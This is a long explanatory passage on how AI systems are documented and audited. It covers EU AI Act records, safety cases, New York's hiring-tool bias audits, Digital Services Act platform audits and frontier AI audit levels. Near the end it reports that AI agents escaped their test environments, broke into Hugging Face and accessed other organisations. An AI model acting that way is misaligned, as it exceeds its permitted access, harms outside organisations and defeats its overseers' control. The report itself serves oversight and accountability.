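Documents must be kept for ten years but logs for at least six months, which could make a decision hard to trace. If an applicant learns after a year that the tool rejected her, the document that calls the risk low will still exist, but the log of her case may not. The log retention period must also suit the system's purpose, so a regulator could argue that a hiring tool needs longer than six months. The 2026 amendments, according to the European Union, also let the AI Office order the companies it supervises to retain data and documents, though an order can't bring back logs that have already been deleted.

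The Code of Practice requires fuller reasons. Under the text in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, signatories must send the AI Office a report that justifies in detail why a model's systemic risks are acceptable. The report must state the company's assumptions about how people will use the model, explain how testers ran and scored each evaluation, and name the foreseeable conditions under which the justification would no longer hold. This last requirement is especially useful because the company commits in advance to what would undermine its conclusion. If one of those conditions occurs, the company must update the report and record what changed, when and why.

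Signatories must include at least five random examples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, and the AI Office can ask for more. The examples show a reader what the test was like, but they are a weak check on the scoring. If the scorer misjudged 2% of the answers, five examples would include a misjudged answer only about 10% of the time.

Companies must also keep track of the key decisions in their risk assessment. They don't have to keep these records in one place and may compile them when the AI Office asks. This saves work, but an explanation assembled two years after the decision may be influenced by hindsight.

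### Writing down the assumptions

Wisakanto and colleagues warn that an entire safety assessment can become invalid when one of its assumptions fails, and that current methods often leave those assumptions undocumented. Their banded method therefore has assessors record the evidence, assumptions and reasoning behind their estimates. For the CV tool, an entry might look like this:

- **Assumption:** recruiters catch 70% of wrongful rejections.
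- **Evidence:** a two-week trial with five recruiters, who knew that the provider was watching.
- **Depends on it:** the claim that residual risk is low.
- **Would show it to be wrong:** recruiters open fewer than 90% of rejected CVs in any month.
- **Who checks:** the hospital's head of recruitment, monthly.

Without this entry, anyone who saw only the 70% figure would miss the trial's main weakness. The entry also links a busy month in the recruitment office to the claim it undermines.

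*Assessing High-Risk Systems* (Buscemi, Deckenbrunnen et al., 2025) gives assessors who start from the AI Act, rather than from a claim, a list of what to look for. It divides the Act's requirements into 11 categories, such as human oversight, fairness and record-keeping, and splits each category into narrower requirements. Each of these has at least one verification method, which is either a control (a check of a safeguard, procedure or document) or a test (a measurement of how the system behaves). The framework also specifies whether each method applies to the data, the model, the company's processes or the finished product.

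For record-keeping, an assessor would confirm four things: that operating logs exist, that version control covers the system's past states, that someone can trace each model to its datasets, and that the company has rules for keeping and deleting records. (The framework attributes the duty to keep logs to Article 18, though it is in Article 19, a reminder that the references in such a list need checking too.)

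Buscemi and colleagues applied the framework to a system that detects cyberattacks inside connected vehicles, which they are working on with a Swedish carmaker. Its records should link the raw network traffic to the scripts that processed it, the training data, each version of the model and the software in the car, along with who changed what, when and why. The example mixes steps the team has taken with steps it should take, and no outsider tried to trace a conclusion back through the records. The example therefore shows that the framework fits a real system, but not yet that the records would be good enough.

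Only about a fifth of the framework's 66 methods are tests. Eight of the nine methods for risk management are controls, and the only test is monitoring the system after release. An assessor could complete most of the list without learning how often the system goes wrong. Buscemi and colleagues say that the framework is not a checklist, and that translating law into technical methods always requires judgement.

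### Safety cases

A safety case organises records around an argument. It starts with a claim that a system is safe enough for a particular use, divides the claim into sub-claims, and gives the evidence for each. Operators of British offshore oil platforms have had to write safety cases since the early 1990s, after the Piper Alpha disaster killed 167 people.

A hospital might claim that it can use the CV tool without an unacceptable risk of wrongful rejection:

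| Sub-claim | Evidence | Challenge |
|---|---|---|
| The tool rejects fewer than 5% of qualified applicants | The provider's test on 1,500 CVs | Do nurses' CVs resemble the ones in the test? |
| Recruiters catch most of the errors | The two-week trial | Would they do so when nobody is watching? |
| The remaining errors don't fall mainly on one group | Error rates by sex and career break | Did anyone compare parents with other applicants? |
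| The hospital will notice if the tool gets worse | A monthly sample of rejected CVs | Is the sample large enough to show a change? |

A reviewer should also question whether the main claim follows from the sub-claims, because all four could be true and the tool still be unacceptable. For example, if blind applicants can't use the upload form, the tool never receives their CVs and none of the four error rates will include them. This kind of omission is hard to see in a folder of test reports, because each report may be accurate about the test it describes.

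### How ten strong claims can support a weak conclusion

A safety case for a general-purpose model would need many more sub-claims, and small doubts accumulate. Suppose a conclusion requires ten independent sub-claims to be true, and the assessors are 95% confident in each:

Confidence in all ten = 0.95^10 ≈ 0.60

Being 95% confident in all ten claims together requires about 99.5% confidence in each. When claims rest on expert judgement, probably no one can tell 95% confidence from 99.5%.

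One reply is that sub-claims are seldom independent. If the same mistake would make several of them false, the doubts overlap and the total doubt is smaller. If an assessor has 95% confidence in each of ten sub-claims but doesn't know how far the doubts overlap, confidence that all ten are true could be anywhere from 50% (no overlap) to 95% (complete overlap).

Another reply is that a system can be safe even if the argument for it fails. The tool might wrongly reject 6% of qualified applicants instead of 5%, but the recruiters might catch more errors than expected. If we are 60% confident that the argument is sound, and the tool would be acceptable in half of the cases where it isn't, we can be 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 80% confident that the tool is acceptable.

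The hospital could also add a separate argument, perhaps based on another hospital's experience with the tool. If the two arguments are independent, 60% confidence in each gives 84% confidence (1 − 0.4 × 0.4) that at least one is sound. The second argument adds much less confidence if both rely on recruiters to catch errors.

Some safety engineers prefer to treat each doubt as a question that somebody has to answer, rather than as a probability to be multiplied with others. They accept the conclusion only when no serious question remains open. This leaves a clear record of what the assessors considered, though it can't cover doubts that nobody raised.

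Given these replies, 60% may well be the wrong figure, but none of them justifies reporting 95% for the whole case. Multiplying still helps to find the weakest part. With nine independent sub-claims at 95% and one at 70%, confidence in all ten is 44%. Raising the weak one to 95% adds 16 percentage points, while raising one of the others to 99.5% adds only two.

### Complete records that explain little

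*From Traceability to Justifiability* (2026) points out that organisations approximate traceability with ticket numbers, build numbers and consistent identifiers. These show how things are related, but even when a company fills in every field, they don't show whether the evidence was good enough for the decision. In the CV example, the record would still link "70%" to the two-week trial even if the trial had been worthless.

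*Model Cards Revisited* (2025) examined model cards, the short documents that developers publish with their AI models. The only traceability information in the cards was basic version numbers and modification dates. The cards never discussed trade-offs, such as those between accuracy and fairness, although ethical guidelines often do.

Safety cases can fail in the same way. In 2006 a British Nimrod aircraft caught fire in flight over Afghanistan and exploded, killing all 14 people on board. The aircraft had a safety case, but the official review found that writing it had become a box-ticking exercise, because those involved assumed the aircraft was safe anyway after 30 years of service.

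The objection is strong when a file contains only identifiers and signatures, but weaker when it also contains reasons, rejected alternatives and unanswered doubts, because a reader can use those to reach a different conclusion from the author's. A regulator could test a file by asking a competent reader to argue from it that the system is not safe enough. If the reader finds nothing in the file to support that argument, either the system is unusually safe or the company has left out the difficult parts.

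### Secrets, personal data and changing models

A provider often can't record everything, because it builds its tool on another company's model. Article 25 requires the two companies to agree in writing on the information and technical access that the provider needs to comply with the Act. Since the 2026 amendments, authorities can fine companies that breach this duty. The duty doesn't apply to suppliers of free, open-source components, unless the component is a general-purpose model.

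A supplier may still want to keep its training data and methods secret. *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems* proposes signed, machine-verifiable statements about what went into a model. The provider of the CV tool could then confirm that it was using the model it had tested, without learning how the supplier had trained it. A signature shows who made a statement and that nobody has altered it since, but the statement could still be false.

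Privacy law also limits the records, because logs of a CV tool contain personal data that the law can require a company to delete sooner than an auditor would like. The conflict is sharpest in tests for bias. The Act requires the provider to delete the data on applicants' ethnicity, and after that nobody can rerun the test on the same people. The provider can keep the code, the method and the totals for each group, so an auditor could check the arithmetic but not whether the data were right.

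Records can also expose the people who work with a system. Chappidi and colleagues surveyed 100 practitioners and found evidence that employees resist record-keeping imposed on them. A log of how often each recruiter overrules the CV tool would help an auditor check the 70%, but a manager could also use it to identify slow workers. Recruiters who expect that may stop overruling the tool, which would weaken the safeguard the log was meant to measure. Logging overrides by team instead of by name would reduce the problem, but the log would no longer show whom to ask about a particular decision.

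If a supplier changes or withdraws its model, nobody may be able to repeat the original test, however complete the record. The provider can ask in its contract for advance notice and temporary access to the old version. It can also run the same 200 CVs through the tool every week. If random variation normally changes about six decisions, 20 changes in one week would strongly suggest that the supplier had altered something, even without an announced update.

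## Who can check an assessment, and what have audits found?

Even complete records give outsiders little assurance until someone independent has read them. The EU AI Act won't require independent review before a CV-screening tool goes on sale, because it lets providers of most Annex III systems check their own compliance. It generally reserves third-party checks for AI in products that already need them, such as lifts and medical devices. Outside scrutiny of the CV tool will therefore depend on regulators, auditors someone chooses to hire, researchers and applicants.

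New York City already requires outside audits of hiring tools, and the EU requires them for the largest online platforms.

### Reviewing the whole decision

When English judges review an official's decision, they generally ask whether the official made it properly, for instance by considering everything relevant and nothing irrelevant, rather than whether it was right. Cobbe and colleagues apply this approach to automated decisions, and a reviewer can use it without knowing how the model works internally. For example, if a hospital screens job applicants' CVs with a tool that receives their employment dates, and gaps in employment have no bearing on the job, a reviewer can find the fault from the list of inputs alone.

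Their framework for reviewability divides a decision process into four stages and twelve steps. The questions in the last column apply the framework to the hospital.

| Stage | Steps | A question for the reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Commissioning | Problem definition, impact assessment, procurement | Did the hospital want better nurses or fewer CVs to read? |
| Model building | Data collection, pre-processing, training, testing | Whose past hiring decisions did the model learn from? |
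| Decision-making | Deployment, use, consequences | How often do recruiters open a rejected CV? |
| Investigation | Audit, disclosure | What did the hospital do about the last set of findings? |

An explanation of the model would cover only part of the second row. If the tool rejects good nurses because the hospital asked its supplier to cut reading time by 80%, the cause is in the first row.

Companies sometimes withhold information for commercial reasons. Cobbe and colleagues also describe "unwitting opacity", where information is missing because nobody thought to write it down. Handing over everything is also a mistake, because a reviewer may learn less from 50,000 unsorted pages than from 50 good ones. Cobbe and colleagues want information to be relevant, accurate, proportionate and comprehensible to the person who will use it, so a court and a data scientist might need quite different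 files on the same tool.

The framework doesn't set a standard for safety or fairness, so the reviewer has to take one from the law or a policy.

### Who can see what

| Reviewer | Usual access | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Internal reviewer | The model, the logs and the staff | Works for the company that wants to sell or use the tool |
| Paid auditor | Whatever the contract allows | The client often picks the auditor and the scope |
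| Regulator | Documents and data on demand, sometimes the model | Few staff, and often no reason to look until something goes wrong |
| Researchers, journalists, applicants | Published reports, and any outputs they can obtain | May not know that an employer uses the tool at all |

An auditor who sees only outputs can send the tool pairs of CVs and compare the answers. This can reveal a gap in interview rates, but only if the test includes the employer's company description. An auditor with access to documents would learn that the description exists and that the provider never tested with it. An auditor with access to the model itself can try thousands of variations, switch safeguards off to see how the model behaves without them, and rerun an old version after an update.

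Documents alone are a poor basis for claims about how a system behaves. *Beyond the Checkbox* (Solarova, Mesarčík and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of the reasons TikTok gives users for showing them a video. TikTok gave the reason "You commented on similar videos" for 34% of the videos it showed to accounts that had never commented on anything. An auditor who trusted these explanations would have repeated the error.

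Regulators can examine more of a system than most paid auditors can, but not always all of it. Under the AI Act, national authorities can demand the documents and datasets of a high-risk system. They can demand its source code only if they need it to judge compliance and other checks have not settled the matter.

### New York audits one number

Since July 2023, New York City has required employers that use certain automated hiring tools to get an independent bias audit every year and publish a summary. City of New York's *Local Law 144 of 2021* (2021) and the rules under it rely on one statistic, which auditors calculate by sex, by race or ethnicity, and for combinations of the two:

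Impact ratio = selection rate of a group / selection rate of the most selected group

If a tool selects 30% of women and 40% of men, the ratio for women is 0.30 / 0.40 = 0.75. American employers have long compared such ratios with 0.8, the rule-of-thumb threshold in federal guidelines below which a regulator may suspect discrimination. The city's law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer can publish 0.75 and keep using the tool, although other discrimination laws still apply.

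The ratio is also less exact than it looks. The table shows the same two selection rates in samples of different sizes.

| Applicants in each group | Women and men selected | Impact ratio | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 15 and 20 | 0.75 | 0.44 to 1.29 |
| 500 | 150 and 200 | 0.75 | 0.63 to 0.89 |
| 5,000 | 1,500 and 2,000 | 0.75 | 0.71 to 0.79 |

With 50 applicants in each group, the result could come from a tool that selects women less than half as often as men, or from one that favours women. An auditor would need about 3,500 applicants in each group to be confident that the true ratio of women's selection rate to men's is below 0.8.

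Small samples can also make a fair tool look biased. A tool that gives men and women the same 40% chance of selection would still score below 0.8 in about a third of audits with 50 applicants per group. The formula always divides by the higher rate, so chance differences in either direction lower the score.

Combining sex with race makes the groups even smaller. Auditors may leave out a group that makes up less than 2% of the data, but they could not leave out a group of 20 in a pool of 1,000 applicants. If the tool selects six of the 20 and the top group's selection rate is 40%, the ratio of the two rates is 0.75. One more selection would raise it to 0.875.

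For tools that produce scores, auditors compare the share of each group that scores above the median. This can miss bias at the cutoff an employer uses. For example, a tool might place half the men and half the women above the median, giving a ratio of 1. If an employer interviews only the top 10%, and that includes 15% of the men but 5% of the women, the ratio for interviews is 0.33.

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) points out that auditors may also exclude certain historical data, such as particular periods, as long as the public summary discloses the choice. The rules leave auditors to decide how to access the algorithm, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. In *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems*, Galdon Clavell and González Sendino (2025) list data reliability and the range of groups covered among the issues that need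 attention. They sell software for these audits, so they know the practical problems but also have a product to promote.

Nobody has to calculate a ratio for parents or check whether the rejected applicants were qualified. The CV tool that penalises career breaks could pass an audit if few applicants of either sex had taken a break and the tool treated men and women with similar breaks alike.

### Who complied?

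For *Null Compliance*, Wright, Muenster and colleagues (2024) had 155 student investigators check 391 employers for the documents the law requires. They found audit reports from 18 employers (fewer than 5%) and notices to applicants from 13.

The other employers may not have broken the law. It covers only tools that substantially assist or replace human judgement, and employers decide for themselves whether theirs does. An employer without a report might use no such tool, might have decided that its tool falls outside the law, or might be ignoring the law. A job applicant can't tell which, and "null compliance" in the paper's title refers to this uncertainty.

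New York City's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces the city's AI hiring law, Local Law 144, and could in principle check whether employers comply. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller published an audit of its enforcement. The audit called enforcement "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), and criticised both the handling of complaints and the accuracy of the department's own reviews. *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026) reports that the Comptroller's team examined 32 companies and found 17 possible breaches, whereas the department had found one.

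The department had particular trouble when an employer neither disclosed its use of AI nor posted an audit. Complaints could not solve this problem, since applicants often don't know that software has screened them. According to Timko and Schmidt in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, the department has promised to adopt most of the Comptroller's recommendations.

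The law used about the simplest measure a legislator could choose, but it failed at the earlier step of finding out who had to apply it. A public register of hiring tools would help identify them more than a better statistic would.

### Europe audits the assessment itself

The Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's law on online platforms, gives auditors a much harder job. Each platform or search engine with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must assess its "systemic risks" every year, such as the spread of illegal content or harm to children, and take measures against them. These assessments consist largely of reasoned judgement in words. The company then hires an outside auditor to give an opinion on whether it met its duties. Recommendation algorithms have been the main AI systems under review, but chatbots are being added. The Commission put ChatGPT on the list of very large search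 engines in August 2026 (Peers, 2026, *Digital Services Act*), so OpenAI will also need these audits.

European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/436* (2024) sets the rules for the auditors. They must reach a "reasonable level of assurance", which in auditing means high but not absolute confidence, and analyse the risk that their own opinion is wrong. Financial auditors traditionally break that risk into three factors:

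Audit risk = inherent risk × control risk × detection risk

Inherent risk is the chance that a breach would occur without any controls. Control risk is the chance that the company's controls miss it, and detection risk is the chance that the auditor misses it too. If inherent risk is 50% and control risk is 40%, an auditor who wants an audit risk of 5% can miss at most a quarter of the breaches that the controls missed, because 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.25 = 0.05.

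An auditor can check a duty such as answering complaints on time fairly well, by pulling a few hundred complaints and counting how many were answered on time. Checking whether a platform adequately assessed a risk to public debate is much harder, because the auditor would first have to decide what an adequate assessment looks like.

For each duty, the auditor's conclusion is positive, positive with comments, or negative. One negative conclusion normally makes the overall opinion negative. According to the European Union's summary of the rules, the auditor must recommend improvements for the problems it identifies, and the company must publish the report within three months of the audit.

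### What the first two rounds found

By one measure, compliance is improving. KPMG, itself one of the auditors, found in its *Analysis of the 2024/2025 Digital Services Act audit reports* (2026) that positive conclusions rose from 72% in the 2024 reports to 79% in the 2025 reports, while negative conclusions fell from 11% to 6%. But 19 of the 23 services in the second round still got a negative overall opinion.

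The results for the risk assessments look quite different from the average:

| Duty, 2025 reports | Positive | Positive with comments | Negative | No conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the documents behind the risk assessment | 87% | 9% | 4% | none |
| Identify and assess the risks | 32% | 45% | 5% | 18% |
| Reduce the risks | 30% | 43% | 9% | 17% |

Auditors were confident about whether the company had kept its papers, but far less sure whether the assessment in them was any good.

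*What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?* (Albert, 2025) reviewed all 19 reports from the first round and found that auditors mostly checked procedure, such as whether a company had a documented process and had linked each risk to a safeguard. For example, platforms must assess risk before launching a feature likely to have a "critical impact", and at least three auditors recommended clearer internal policies on when to do this. None of those three told its client that a particular launch should have been assessed, which would have required deciding how large an impact is critical.

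DSA Observatory's *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits* (2025) reports that platforms also defined some of the compliance benchmarks they were audited against. It describes their disclosure as welcome, because outsiders can then challenge the benchmarks.

Solarova and colleagues compared four first-round audit reports, on YouTube, Facebook, Instagram and TikTok, to see how auditors checked the same legal duties. One duty bans advertising based on profiling when a platform knows "with reasonable certainty" that the user is a minor. YouTube's auditor reported that the platform sorted minors from adults with reasonable accuracy, but gave no accuracy figure. Meta's auditor treated a user's stated age as reasonable certainty, so a 13-year-old who claimed to be 20 would count as an adult. On a different duty, TikTok's auditor said it could not get enough evidence about every change to the recommendation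 system during the year.

The platforms whose auditors made claims without publishing evidence received positive conclusions, while TikTok received negative ones where its auditor acknowledged limits. Four reports are too few to establish a general pattern, and the confidential versions may contain the tests missing from the published ones. But if the pattern is real, an auditor that tests carefully and reports the gaps makes its client look worse than one that doesn't.

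### How X changed its auditor

In the first round of audits, FTI Consulting, which audited X (formerly Twitter), was the only auditor to give negative conclusions on a platform's duties to assess and reduce systemic risks. It found that X had not properly analysed how its recommendations, advertising and use of data affected those risks. X said a separate assessment of the data risks existed, but never produced it.

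Auditors gave no conclusion on these duties for four other platforms, because the Commission was already investigating those platforms. An industry group that includes EY, Deloitte, KPMG and BDO had advised auditors to give no conclusion in many such cases, because the Commission might hold evidence they had not seen. Albert suspects that the auditors also feared liability if the Commission later disagreed.

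X declined to follow FTI's recommendations and hired BDO for the second round. BDO withheld its conclusions on matters the Commission was investigating. According to KPMG's figures, X received no negative conclusions on individual duties, but BDO's overall opinion was still negative because of the number of investigations. For the same reason, the auditor of Facebook and Instagram gave no overall opinion.

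Companies can legally change auditors, and some EU audit rules require them to do so from time to time to stop audit firms getting too close to their clients. X's change of auditor shows a different danger, that a company can replace an auditor for being too independent. Requiring a change every few years would not prevent that, because the company would still choose the replacement.

### The 2026 reports and the Meta case

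Companies were still publishing the third round of reports in early December 2026. Scott and Jahangir (2026), in *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports*, found that most companies now compare their protection of children with guidelines that the Commission issued in July 2025. Those guidelines give auditors a benchmark that the companies didn't write. FTI rated Pornhub non-compliant on protecting minors for the second year running, rejecting the company's argument that site-wide age checks would drive people to less safe sites.

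Most companies treated generative AI as an emerging threat in 2025, but it now appears throughout the risk assessments. Google has added the risk that people use AI when thinking about suicide. X acknowledges that AI makes sexual images of real people cheaper to produce, but it mostly discusses images made elsewhere, even though the Commission is investigating X's own chatbot, Grok, over such images. X's assessment would still pass an audit that checked only whether it mentions the risk.

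The public can now do some of this checking because Tech Policy Press, Scott and Jahangir's outlet, has built a searchable library of the reports. People can connect the library to an AI assistant. The search finds only exact words, so it can miss a passage that describes the same risk differently.

The most direct challenge to a company's risk estimate has come from the regulator. On 3 December, the European Commission announced that it had preliminarily found that Meta did not properly assess the severity and probability of scam advertisements on Facebook and Instagram (*Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act*, 2026). Meta had identified the risk, which remained largely unchanged through four annual assessments. But according to the Commission, Meta had not looked closely enough at scammers' recurring tactics, such as AI-generated videos of public figures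 recommending an investment.

The finding is preliminary and Meta can contest it. If the Commission confirms it, the fine could reach 6% of Meta's worldwide annual turnover. The Commission drew on public evidence, Meta's answers to its questions and complaints from three national authorities. It opened the case in April 2024 and took more than two and a half years to reach this preliminary view. In the first round of audits, the auditor of both platforms declined to give a conclusion on these duties because the case was open.

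### Levels of assurance for advanced AI

Developers of the most advanced AI models have mostly chosen which outsiders test their models and how much those outsiders see. The EU's Code of Practice limits this a little by requiring signatories, in most cases, to bring in independent evaluators for models with systemic risk. Signatories can skip the independent evaluation if the model is similar to one already shown to be safe, or if they searched and found nobody qualified.

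Brundage and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, propose audits of a developer's safety and security practices as a whole, including its claims about them, rather than of a single model. They define four AI Assurance Levels. The first is a time-limited audit of particular systems with limited access, much like the outside testing that some developers already arrange. The fourth is continuous verification that is designed to work even if the developer tries to deceive the auditor and might be strong enough to support a treaty between countries.

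Readers can use the levels to judge how much an auditor could have missed. Two auditors might both report "no serious weakness", one after two weeks with an ordinary customer's access and the other after a year with access to the training logs, internal models and staff. Without a label stating the level, a developer can publicise either result in the same words. The label doesn't measure risk, because a model can be dangerous or harmless whatever the level of its audit.

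Deep access creates a security risk, because someone could steal the model from an auditor who has a copy. The proposal therefore calls for access that is both deep and secure. It also covers the risks of letting companies pay their own auditors, and possible alternatives.

### The AI Office begins to ask questions

Since 2 August 2026, the Commission, through its AI Office, has had the power to evaluate general-purpose models itself, restrict their access to the EU market and fine their developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*).

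The EU's AI rules faced their first enforcement test that summer, after AI agents got out of their test environments. OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, and a recent Anthropic model had gained access to three other organisations. Both companies volunteered documents, but the AI Office found them insufficient and sent formal requests for information about security, external evaluation and how the companies monitor the use of their models, according to Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026).

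Lawyers disagree about whether the EU AI Act applies to tests run before a model goes on the market. Constantin (2026), in *'AI must remain under human direction'*, reports that some think the Act's research exemption covers these tests. If they are right, the AI Office could examine a model once it is on the market but might have no say over an earlier experiment that harms an outside company.

Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, reports that the Commission was still assessing the replies on 6 December, although formal investigations could begin that month. Four months after the Commission gained its powers, its only publicly known use of them was to send written questions. To establish how the agents behave, the AI Office would need the incident logs or its own tests, in addition to the companies' replies.

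### Do audits reward paperwork?

Critics of auditing say that auditors concentrate on whatever is easy to check, so companies learn to produce it. The conclusions in the DSA reports fit this complaint well, though assessing a risk is also harder than keeping documents. They also say that an audit helps a company deflect criticism. For example, an employer can respond to parents' complaints about a tool by pointing to a published impact ratio of 0.9, even if no auditor has tested the tool for bias against parents.

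Supporters of auditing usually answer that the field is young and needs proper standards. *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (2024) proposes a "criterion audit", modelled on financial auditing, in which the auditor tests the company against criteria set beforehand, and uses New York's bias audit as its example. For the DSA, "assess the risk adequately" could become several narrower questions that two auditors would probably answer the same way, such as whether the company looked at every scam tactic that users reported more than 1,000 times in the past year.

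But a company can write its assessment to fit the questions, and scammers will invent tactics that aren't on the list. Solarova and colleagues want clearer expectations, but they warn that too much standardisation would produce rigid rules that can't keep up with changing algorithms. Criteria are most useful for setting a minimum that leaves auditors some time to look for unlisted problems.

More access would help with the complaint about paperwork. Solarova and colleagues propose that auditors create simulated users and watch what the algorithm does. To check compliance with the ban on profiling minors, for instance, an auditor could set up accounts with a stated age of 15, have half of them watch football videos and half watch make-up videos, and compare the advertisements each group sees. If the advertisements differ systematically, the platform is probably using the accounts' behaviour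 to choose them.

An audit with simulated users tests the system rather than the company's description of it, and doesn't require the company's cooperation. But small choices, such as how long each account stays online, can change the result, and a platform may alter its algorithm before the report comes out. Simulated users also can't show what happens to real teenagers who lied about their age, so the auditor still needs some of the platform's own data.

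Independence is harder to fix while the company under audit pays the auditor. Solarova and colleagues mention publicly funded auditors and adversarial audits as neglected alternatives. Another option is for the company to keep paying but the regulator to assign the auditor. That would have prevented X from replacing FTI with a firm likely to stay silent. The regulator would need to know which firms are competent, which is difficult when three firms carried out 17 of the first 19 DSA audits.

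Liability could make auditors more careful, but the DSA audits suggest that it can also discourage them from giving an opinion. If an auditor earns €1 million from an audit and sees a 5% chance that the regulator will later contradict its opinion, at a cost of €30 million in claims, its expected loss is €1.5 million. The auditor therefore does better by giving no opinion, and raising the penalty for mistakes would strengthen that incentive.

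A regulator could instead protect auditors from liability if they disclose their evidence and reasoning but turn out to be wrong, while keeping liability for those who were negligent or hid what they found. It could also discourage auditors from withholding conclusions by requiring those who do to publish the tests they ran and the results. Albert notes that one legal scholar doubts whether auditors are allowed to withhold their conclusions at all during an investigation. When Albert wrote in December 2025, the Commission had not formally addressed the question.
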